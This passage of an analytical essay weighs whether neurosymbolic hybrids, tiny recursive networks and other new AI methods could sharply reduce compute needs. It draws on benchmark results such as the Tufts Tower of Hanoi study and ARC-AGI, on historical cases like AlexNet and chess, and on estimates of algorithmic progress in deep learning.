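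If Marcus is right, extra data and compute are an inefficient substitute for a rule, because they cover more cases but never all of them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a Tufts University robotics study as support. He says the networks it tested work on small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but fail on larger ones, while a hybrid performs much better and uses nearly 100 times less energy.

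### A robot plays the Tower of Hanoi

The study, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), came from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory and compared a hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers used a simulated robot arm, with coloured blocks instead of discs, and trained and tested everything on a single RTX 4090.

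They adapted π0 to the task with 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. One version received only the command to play Towers of Hanoi. Another received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of moving blocks, none of which showed a complete game. One network locates the blocks, several small ones carry out parts of a move, and an ordinary planning program decides which moves to make. People labelled the steps in the demonstrations and specified which arrangements could follow which. A logic program then found rules that fitted this information. Before each game, a person also specified the starting arrangement and the goal.

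| | π0 | π0 with a correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid used about an eightieth as much energy as π0 in training. Both systems trained on the same card, so energy is a reasonable guide to compute, and the training times differ by a similar factor. Scheutz told Tech Briefs that the hybrid saves time because it has to learn only the sub-skills, not the whole task. When playing, the hybrid used about a tenth as much energy per game and didn't need the graphics card. π0 failed most of its games, so it used about 27 times as much energy as the hybrid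 per completed game.

With three blocks, the hybrid won mainly because it was better at picking up blocks and putting them down, and reasoning had little to do with it. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move has an 87 percent chance of success, all seven will succeed 38 percent of the time, close to π0's measured success rate of 34 percent. At 99 percent per move, all seven will succeed 93 percent of the time, close to the hybrid's 95 percent. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to poor movements rather than to moves in the wrong order.

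The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus. It takes 15 moves, so by the same calculation π0 should have succeeded about 12 percent of the time, but it never did. π0 started with the first move of the three-block game, which is wrong for four. The version with a correct plan made the same mistake, even though it was told the right place for the block.

A similar division of labour has worked for simulated household chores. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model that reads images and text finds the few facts relevant to a chore, and a planner works out the actions. The system succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in two simulators. Small models with the planner were more reliable than much larger models without it.

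### Learning games from built-in concepts

The Tufts hybrid had to work out only a few rules, whereas EMPA, the program mentioned earlier that starts with concepts of objects, physics and goals, works out the rules of a whole video game. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built EMPA to learn new games the way people do, and describe it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021).

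EMPA describes a game by how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses. With ten types of object, there are more than 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA doesn't have to check them all, because it can work out most parts separately. If a key hasn't yet touched a door, it plans a way to bring them together. It then uses the most likely description to simulate the game and search for a way to win.

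The researchers tested EMPA on 90 simple games and compared it with 300 people. They scored players on how many levels they finished and how few actions they took. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 games. DDQN, a standard deep learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could finish the game within 500 actions, while DDQN took 100,000 to win four of the five levels and never won the fifth.

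This saved a great deal of experience, but it is unclear whether it saved any compute. EMPA could use up to 24 hours of computing on a game that people learned in minutes, partly because the game software was slow. The researchers also gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and told it which object it controlled and which were walls. All 90 games were written in the same programming language as EMPA's descriptions, so the rules it had to find were of a kind it could already represent. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well elsewhere.

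A later system, TheoryCoder, relies less on concepts that people wrote by hand. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), an LLM writes the game's rules in Python, which can express games that EMPA's language can't. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) explains that when these rules give a wrong prediction, TheoryCoder sends the error back to the LLM to fix. The knowledge that Tsividis and colleagues built into EMPA by hand now comes from an LLM, which took far more compute to train than EMPA used.

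### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC-AGI-1 is older than ARC-AGI-3 and consists of puzzles rather than games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. In 2025, very small networks began to beat some well-known LLMs on both.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. Its design, inspired by the brain, pairs a slow part that sets the overall direction with a fast part that works on details. HRM scored 40.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples, plus many altered copies of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, an LLM, scored 34.5 percent.

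ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, and it scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the ARC-AGI-1 test cost $148.50 for 100 puzzles, including training. At 2025 compute prices, $148.50 would buy about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The foundation also tested which parts of the method made it work. The brain-inspired design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 percentage points. A loop that feeds the network's answer back in for improvement mattered much more. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that HRM and two other looping networks steadily improved their answers over 16 steps, while two designs without such a loop did not.

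HRM also depends heavily on training for the particular puzzles in the test. Its training data include the example pairs from those puzzles, though not the answers it has to produce. Trained on these pairs alone, it still scored 31 percent. When solving a puzzle, HRM receives an identification number instead of the examples. It must have learned in training which change goes with that number, so it can't solve a new puzzle without further training.

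### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM stores a current answer and a set of internal notes. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once. It repeats this cycle three times per step, for up to 16 steps. TRM scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, an LLM with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8 and 1.3 percent.

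Training the network for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s. If the GPUs ran at full speed, that is about 10²¹ FLOP, 100,000 times less than a frontier training run. But the network is so small that this is up to 17 times as much compute per parameter as Chinchilla used.

TRM also needs more compute to run than one would expect from its size. The 16 steps take a total of 336 passes through the network. TRM repeats them on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and chooses the most common answer. For a grid of 900 squares, this takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per puzzle, about what an LLM with 100 billion parameters uses to write 20,000 tokens.

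Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured the effect of these repetitions. A published version of TRM scored 40 percent with the vote and 29.25 percent with a single attempt. TRM reached most of its accuracy after the first step. When they gave it the wrong identification numbers, it scored zero, so it has the same limitation as HRM.

When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the network's layers and cut the number of repetitions to keep the compute similar, its score on difficult Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4 to 79.5 percent. She suspects that a larger network memorises the small training set instead of learning the rules. The design also needs adjusting for each type of puzzle, since the version that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes.

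An even smaller program, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reports that it solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

### BDH-CQ

In August 2026 the company Pathway announced a small model, with 150 million parameters, that can attempt a new puzzle without further training. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model reads the example pairs one after another, updating an internal memory but not its parameters, then works on the new grid in repeated steps without writing out its reasoning.

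BDH-CQ scored 29.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and took 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an H200, a data-centre chip. That is at most about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per puzzle, a fifth of the estimate for TRM. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle, but that included training, and Pathway has not published BDH-CQ's training cost.

Engdahl and colleagues also tested the model on new puzzles they had made. It copied patterns and extended lines perfectly, even over longer distances than in the examples. When it had to sort coloured bars by height, it was nearly always right with up to five bars but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. A sorting program that works for five bars also works for eight, so BDH-CQ had not learned the kind of general rule Marcus wants.

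### Four questions to ask about a claimed saving

- Is the baseline fair?
- Is the task narrow?
- Did people build in knowledge, or did the system learn from another model's output?
- Does the saving grow or shrink with scale?

For the Tufts hybrid, the baseline is the most doubtful part. Duggan and colleagues kept a default setting designed for a different kind of movement data, although they found that turning it off did not change the overall pattern. They also used the default number of training steps, which may have been more than π0 needed. Giving π0 a correct plan made it worse, whereas its developers had found that breaking tasks into steps helped. *NS-VLA* (2026) also reports better results with planning, as a VLA with a symbolic plan succeeded in 60 percent of trials on a real robot, compared with 40 percent for a rival VLA. So π0 could probably have done better, but it would have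 to improve enormously to close an eightyfold gap in training energy.

The task is very narrow, and the links that people supplied nearly gave the hybrid the rules of the game. However, the energy gap would be much larger if the figures included π0's original training. That training prepared π0 for many tasks, while the hybrid can do only one. If each new task took as much energy to learn as this one, the hybrid would use as much energy to learn 80 tasks as π0 used in its 40-hour training run, and π0 might be able to learn several tasks in one such run.

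How much BDH-CQ saves depends on which prices one compares. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that BDH-CQ is 57 times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2 percent. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent, the difference fell to about elevenfold. Elsewhere, their paper gives BDH-CQ's cost as $0.0027 for the same score, which would reduce the difference to threefold. Luna's price also has to cover OpenAI's other costs and any profit, while the figure for BDH-CQ covers only chip rental.

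Luna can also write, program and answer questions, while BDH-CQ solves only coloured-grid puzzles. BDH-CQ's training data include ARC-Heavy, a large collection of puzzles that LLMs helped to write, so it also depends on compute used by those LLMs. Pathway says that models of this type with between 1 billion and 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like those of transformers. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduced the underlying design, reports language performance comparable to a transformer's. If so, a Pathway model that could do what an LLM does would need roughly as much training compute as an LLM.

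### Do today's agents already combine networks with rules?

LLM developers can reply that they have already adopted the most useful symbolic methods. Their agents write and run programs. AI systems for mathematics can write proofs in a formal language, so a simple program can check every step. ARC Prize found that when GPT-6 Astra could run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote its own maze solver, planners and a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Marcus thinks the use of such tools vindicates neurosymbolic AI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, also concludes that the best approaches combine learning with explicit structure and efficient search.

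A chip can multiply two numbers in one operation, whereas an LLM with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token of its answer. But an LLM that passes the calculation to a program still has to write the request, so it saves only the tokens it would have used to work out the answer.

Developers often use more compute when answers can be checked, because it is worth generating many attempts and keeping the one that works. According to ARC Prize, a system by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly improve its answers raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, needed up to three days for some problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers also use tests and proof checkers to decide which answers to reward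 in reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute.

Still, even if a hybrid costs more to run, using it may cost less than training a better model to reach the same score. Some agents that rely heavily on code are also fairly cheap to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OPINE-World, in which one agent plays an ARC-AGI-3 game while another writes and tests a program that simulates the game. OPINE-World scored 78.4 percent on the public games for $1,040, whereas GPT-6 Astra's runs on the hidden games cost at least $17,000. The two sets of games differ, so this is only weak evidence that writing programs saves inference compute.

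Adding code and checkers to a model has not removed the need for a large training run. ARC Prize concluded in 2025 that AI could reliably automate a task if its answers were easy to check and the underlying model contained enough knowledge of the subject. For example, a proof checker can reject a bad proof, but the model has to supply the ideas for a good one.

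## Did earlier changes of method in AI lower the compute required?

Hybrids and very small networks have not yet replaced deep learning at any broad task, so they can't show what happens to compute when a new method takes over. AI has been through several such changes. Whether compute fell depends on which of three amounts one looks at:

- *Matching compute* is what the new method needs to equal the old method's best result.
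- *First-win compute* is what the new method used when it first beat the old one.
- *Ten-year compute* is what developers spend on the new method a decade later.

A method can have low matching compute and very high ten-year compute. Byrnes forecasts first-win compute, because he predicts how much compute the first brain-like AGI will need to do things that LLMs cannot.

### AlexNet and hand-designed features

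Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on features that people had designed. A typical program measured patterns of light and dark in thousands of small patches and combined the measurements into a long list of numbers. Only the last step, which matched the list to an object's name, involved much learning. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, learned its features from the pixels instead.

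The standard test was ImageNet, a contest with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet missed the right answer on 17.0 percent of the 2010 test pictures, compared with 25.7 percent for the best hand-designed system. They trained it in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards.

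The sizes of AlexNet's layers imply that it needed about 1.4 billion FLOP to process a picture and about three times that to learn from one. Training went through the 1.2 million pictures roughly 90 times, so it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An RTX 4090 at full speed could do that in less than two hours. The version that won the 2012 contest took several times more compute because it averaged the answers of seven networks, but a single network would have won easily, with an error rate of 18.2 percent against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

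AlexNet, which was trained on two gaming cards, used roughly five times as much compute as the system it replaced. That estimate is based on the earlier system with the 25.7 percent error rate, which took about 3.5 days on one 16-processor machine for each of its two sets of features. At 10 billion FLOP/s per processor, a week of work comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Some other competitors used more hardware. *Large-Scale Image Classification* (Lin, 2011) describes a hand-designed system that ran hundreds of programs in parallel to extract its features within a day.

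AlexNet passed the old record before its training ended, so matching that record took less compute than its full training run. The compute needed to match the record then kept falling. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a newer network could reach AlexNet's level with 44 times less compute, using about 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. That is probably less than the earlier hand-designed system had needed for a worse result.

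| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed features before AlexNet | 2011 | About 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Newer network reaching AlexNet's level | 2019 | 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 2025 | Up to 7 × 10²² |

Ten years after AlexNet, GPT-4 used about 40 million times as much compute. GPT-4 does far more than recognise objects, so V-JEPA 2 is a closer comparison. It used up to 140,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

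AlexNet's training run would have been little help in predicting these later totals. The table also leaves out how much compute the old method would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed to reach that performance, but they did not try to estimate the reduction. If adding more hand-designed features had stopped helping, the old method might not have matched AlexNet with any amount of compute.

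### Chess and Go

Chess programs can use compute to train before a game and to search during it (inference compute). IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, depended on search. Sutton (2019) notes in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay discussed below, that learning did not play a big role in the program. Nearly all its compute was therefore inference compute. AlphaZero reversed this balance by playing 40 million training games and then examining far fewer positions per move than Deep Blue.

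Learning can replace search because the number of possible positions grows quickly with each move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead without shortcuts means examining 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion. A program that has learned to consider only the five most promising moves examines 5⁶, or about 16,000. This is more than 100,000 times fewer, although a neural network takes longer to evaluate each one. Deep Blue used shortcuts, so the real difference was smaller than in this example.

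Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes T FLOP and reduces the compute per move from R to r. The trained program has saved compute overall only after

n = T / (R − r)

moves. If training takes a billion times as much compute as it saves on one move, the program breaks even after a billion moves, or about 12 million games of 80 moves. A popular program can reach that total, but a machine built for a few matches against one champion cannot. Stockfish, now one of the strongest chess programs, also combines search with a trained network, and its users share the benefit of training that somebody else has paid for.

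Matching Deep Blue at chess now takes so little inference compute that a phone can beat a world champion, but training compute has risen from almost nothing.

Hernandez and Brown calculate that AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go with eight times less training compute. They also suggest that if DeepMind had simply enlarged DQN, an earlier network that learned video games, reaching the level of the original AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute, or worse. Nobody has run that experiment. If the guess is right, a change of method has already produced a saving as large as the one Byrnes predicts. But Hernandez and Brown also count AlphaZero among the largest training runs of its period. DeepMind used its better methods with a lot of compute to do something new, rather than to reproduce earlier results with very little compute.

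### What *The Bitter Lesson* implies

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more compute eventually does better. Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed.

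He says search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use almost unlimited compute. In speech recognition, for instance, some entrants to a US government competition in the 1970s used expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later used less built-in knowledge and even more computation, and performed better still.

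Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" makes no claim about how much compute a learning program needs to match an expert-written one, though people often cite it as evidence against AI that needs far less compute. Suppose an expert-written program gets 20 percent of answers wrong and cannot improve, while a learning program can reach 5 percent with enough compute. Sutton predicts that the learning program will eventually outperform the expert-written one. His argument would be the same whether the learning program needed ten times as much compute as the expert-written one to reach 20 percent, or a tenth as much.

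Byrnes's forecast is compatible with much of Sutton's essay. He expects a fairly simple learning algorithm that acquires its own knowledge, which is close to what Sutton recommends. EMPA, the game-learning program described earlier, fits less well, because Sutton warns against building in simple ideas of space, objects and other agents, and EMPA started with several of these. Its successor TheoryCoder gets more of its knowledge from an LLM, as Sutton would have predicted.

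In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, even when given more compute. They attribute breakthroughs to more efficient search, for example through better starting assumptions or a learned estimate of which positions are good. This is a better objection to the essay than the existence of small models.

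Building assumptions about images into AlexNet reduced the compute it needed. Nearby pixels tend to belong together, so the designers had each unit in the first layer process only a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. Processing the whole picture would have required each unit to take in 150,528 numbers, about 400 times as many. They also made the network look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, so it had to learn each one only once.

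Sutton accepts that modern vision networks include assumptions of this kind. The useful distinction is therefore between knowledge that still helps when a system has more data and compute and knowledge that eventually holds it back. It can be hard to tell which kind a method contains before anyone has tried it at a larger scale.

### Why cheaper methods can raise total spending

If a method makes each use ten times cheaper, total spending falls only if use grows less than tenfold. When greater efficiency instead increases total consumption, economists call it the Jevons paradox. AI has followed this pattern for at least a decade.

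Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year, while the compute available per dollar grew 1.5-fold. Together, these gains would cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of 4.5 a year. Investment in computing hardware still grew about 2.5-fold a year. Over ten years, these rates would make the same performance more than 3 million times cheaper and increase annual investment nearly 10,000-fold.

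Scaling laws help explain why. Suppose a new method needs a thousandth of the compute at every level of loss. With the value of α given earlier, 0.05, a developer who keeps spending as much as before gets a loss 29 percent lower:

1,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.71

The developer can either match the old model for a thousandth of the price or build a much better one for the same price. A company with strong competitors has good reason to build the better model. If that model can also do work that customers will pay for, the company can afford to spend more on the next one.

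This pattern depends on the method continuing to improve with scale. Few people would pay for a data centre to play chess when a phone is good enough. Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network got worse at Sudoku when she made it larger and gave it fewer repetitions, so her design gave developers little reason to buy more hardware for that puzzle. A method that reached human-level ability on one gaming card and then stopped improving would break the pattern, but one that kept improving would probably attract investment even if its first success took very little compute.

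### Small beginnings

Important methods have often worked first on small computers. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a design that researchers used to read handwritten digits in the 1980s. Epoch AI lists a 1989 digit-recognition system from AT&T at 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An RTX 4090 could in principle do that much arithmetic in about two milliseconds.

This history is a useful precedent for Byrnes. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks while most of the field preferred other methods. Their approach then beat the alternatives on ImageNet by a wide margin, using hardware that a hobbyist could buy. Someone who judged neural networks only by their results in the 1990s might not have expected this.

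The same history also supports his critics' view. AlexNet came 23 years after the AT&T system and used nearly 3 million times as much compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that such networks required too much computation to use on large numbers of detailed pictures until graphics cards became powerful enough. The networks also needed more data than earlier researchers had. Most labelled collections had only tens of thousands of pictures until projects such as ImageNet, which eventually had over 15 million.

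Better algorithms also helped. AlexNet's units used a simpler formula than usual to turn their inputs into an output. In a test, a smaller network using this formula reached the same training error six times faster than with the usual one. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older formula. Another technique, dropout, roughly doubled the number of training steps but stopped the network from memorising its examples. The team therefore used some of the compute it saved to get a better result.

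"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced AlexNet, said its results could be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. The field went on to use far more computing power and data. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 million times AlexNet's total.

Researchers needed only small hardware to show that convolutional networks worked, and later to win a contest in recognising photographs, but the broad abilities of current AI required larger hardware. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to get from a small demonstration to general intelligence without a similar increase in scale, and neither AlexNet nor chess is an example of that.

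### How large a saving can a better algorithm give?

Outside AI, a change of method can reduce the computation required by a factor of a thousand or more. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes roughly n² steps for n items. Quicksort, which repeatedly divides the list into smaller and larger items, takes about n × log₂ n on average. This reduces the number of steps about 100-fold for 1,000 items and about 50,000-fold for a million. Tests on short lists alone would therefore greatly underestimate the difference on long ones.

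If the brain's learning method has a similar advantage over deep learning, small experiments might not show how large that advantage is. But a method that outperforms others on small problems may do worse than them on large ones, for example if it has to check every possible explanation.

Large savings can also accumulate gradually. Hernandez and Brown discuss software for mixed-integer programming, which covers planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews an airline assigns to a flight. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems, better software made solutions about 500,000 times faster over roughly 20 years, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. The software's speed doubled every 13 months, so a thousandfold gain took nearly 11 years. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark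 and did the analysis.

Neither example involves learning, so we can't infer from them whether the brain's method needs thousands of times less compute than deep learning. But they show that a saving of that size is not absurd in itself.

### Earlier promises of leaner AI

Some researchers kept developing hand-designed vision methods after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In 2013, *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, proposed a method that used several layers, as neural networks do, but kept the hand-designed features. The paper reported that the method was competitive with deep networks and took less computation to train.

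The system named the right object in its top five guesses 79.2 percent of the time, up from about 76 percent without the extra layer. AlexNet scored 83.0 percent, or 81.7 percent when it saw only the original version of each test picture. Training the system took about a day on a cluster with 200 processor cores and no graphics cards. If each core could perform 10 billion to 40 billion FLOP/s, a day at full speed would total 1.7 × 10¹⁷ to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a range that includes AlexNet's total. Training took less time than AlexNet's and did not require special graphics-card software, but any reduction in FLOP was probably small.

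Simonyan and colleagues also found that combining the answers of the two systems gave a score of 85.6 percent, better than either system alone, so the hand-designed features still contained something useful. But in 2014, Simonyan and Zisserman introduced VGG, a family of convolutional networks without those features. Hernandez and Brown tested one version and found that it became more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way. Simonyan and Zisserman had earlier proposed an alternative to deep learning that needed less compute, but they moved to a form of deep learning that needed more because it gave better results.

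Sparsity, one of the most obvious ways the brain differs from ordinary neural networks, has a better record. Hawkins's company, Numenta, advertises speed gains from running sparse networks, but these gains don't show whether a brain-like algorithm would learn with less compute. GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition network, gives some evidence about learning. Its designers were inspired mainly by sparsity but arranged the calculations in dense blocks that suited existing hardware.

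Hernandez and Brown found that GoogLeNet could match AlexNet with 4.3 times less training compute. It needed only an eleventh as many passes through the pictures, though each pass took 2.6 times as much computation. An idea with some similarity to the brain thus saved both data and compute, but the saving was hundreds of times smaller than Byrnes expects, and the idea improved deep learning rather than replacing it. Transformers similarly matched an older translation network with 61 times less compute.

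### How much can so few cases prove?

These examples are a poor sample of the methods researchers have tried. People remember AlexNet because it won, and they call a method a new paradigm partly because it later attracted large investments. Methods that saved compute on a small task and never spread are much less likely to appear in a history of AI. Counting only famous successes would therefore exaggerate how often a new method leads to more spending.

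Hernandez and Brown looked mainly at tasks that had received a lot of investment and on which AI had clearly improved. They warn that the same techniques might reduce compute much less on other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning. They also believe their approach misses the largest gains, because it measures compute savings only after some system has reached a given level of performance. A breakthrough that made a task possible for the first time could have cut the compute required by a factor of 100 or more without appearing in their figures.

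A run of failed promises would not prove much either. Suppose researchers had promised a thousandfold reduction in compute from three earlier projects, and all three had failed. If each had a 63 percent chance of success, all three would still fail about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard three failures would only just rule out a success rate that high. Thirty failures would rule out rates above about 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent and equally promising, but an algorithm based on a correct understanding of the cortex might have little in common with those that failed.

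Genewein and colleagues think that true paradigm changes and their effects are nearly impossible to predict. History is a better guide to what developers do after a method succeeds. In image recognition and Go, the compute needed to match earlier results fell, but developers used the savings to attempt harder tasks, and the largest training runs grew.

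## How much cheaper has deep learning itself become?

GoogLeNet and the transformer reduced the compute needed to match older results without replacing deep learning, and developers have kept finding further reductions since. A rival paradigm therefore has to beat the deep learning of its own time. Suppose a new method arrives in 2030 and needs a thousandth of the compute that LLMs need now. If LLM developers have cut their requirement a hundredfold by then, the new method's advantage is only tenfold. Deep learning's record also gives some idea of how large a reduction better algorithms can produce.

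### Measuring the gains

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If matching a certain model took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ now, the year's progress was fourfold. The usual measure counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

Researchers have two ways to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. They can pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Or they can gather many models and fit a formula that relates performance to compute and date. The data for both methods is poor because companies seldom disclose training compute and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

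*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to models from 2012 to 2023, based on how well each predicted two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's first summary gave a range of 5 to 14 months, and the published paper gives a wider one of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

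Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability instead of text prediction. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale and assumed that

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

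That result depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

Anson Ho, who led both studies, published a higher estimate in February 2026 in an Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also concedes a criticism of the 2024 study, which assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given date. Without that assumption, progress could have been up to nine times slower.

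Ho also finds the tenfold figure puzzling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM, came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. The two networks do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### The switch to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where such gains came from. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold total improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove an improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. The improvements they tested included changes to how a network represents word order and how quickly it adjusts its parameters during training.

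In small training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Other research suggested further factors of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 from better data, and 1.6 from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, these come to 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

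The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers, where C is the training compute. They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a large model in 2023 by their reckoning:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
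|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data, following Chinchilla | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes tested | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The savings in the first two rows grow with scale. Savings of this kind make up 88 percent of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues think the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in their curves.

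### An advantage that grows without new ideas

The two exponents show how a single invention can look like years of continuing progress. For equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. The fitted curves give these values:

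| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 19,000-fold |

If researchers had never improved the transformer after inventing it, but developers had used five times more compute each year, its advantage over LSTMs would still have grown by a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9, every year. Someone who measured progress against LSTMs would have found that algorithms nearly doubled in efficiency annually, even though comparing each new transformer with the previous year's design would have shown no improvement. The apparent progress would have stopped if developers had stopped increasing their compute.

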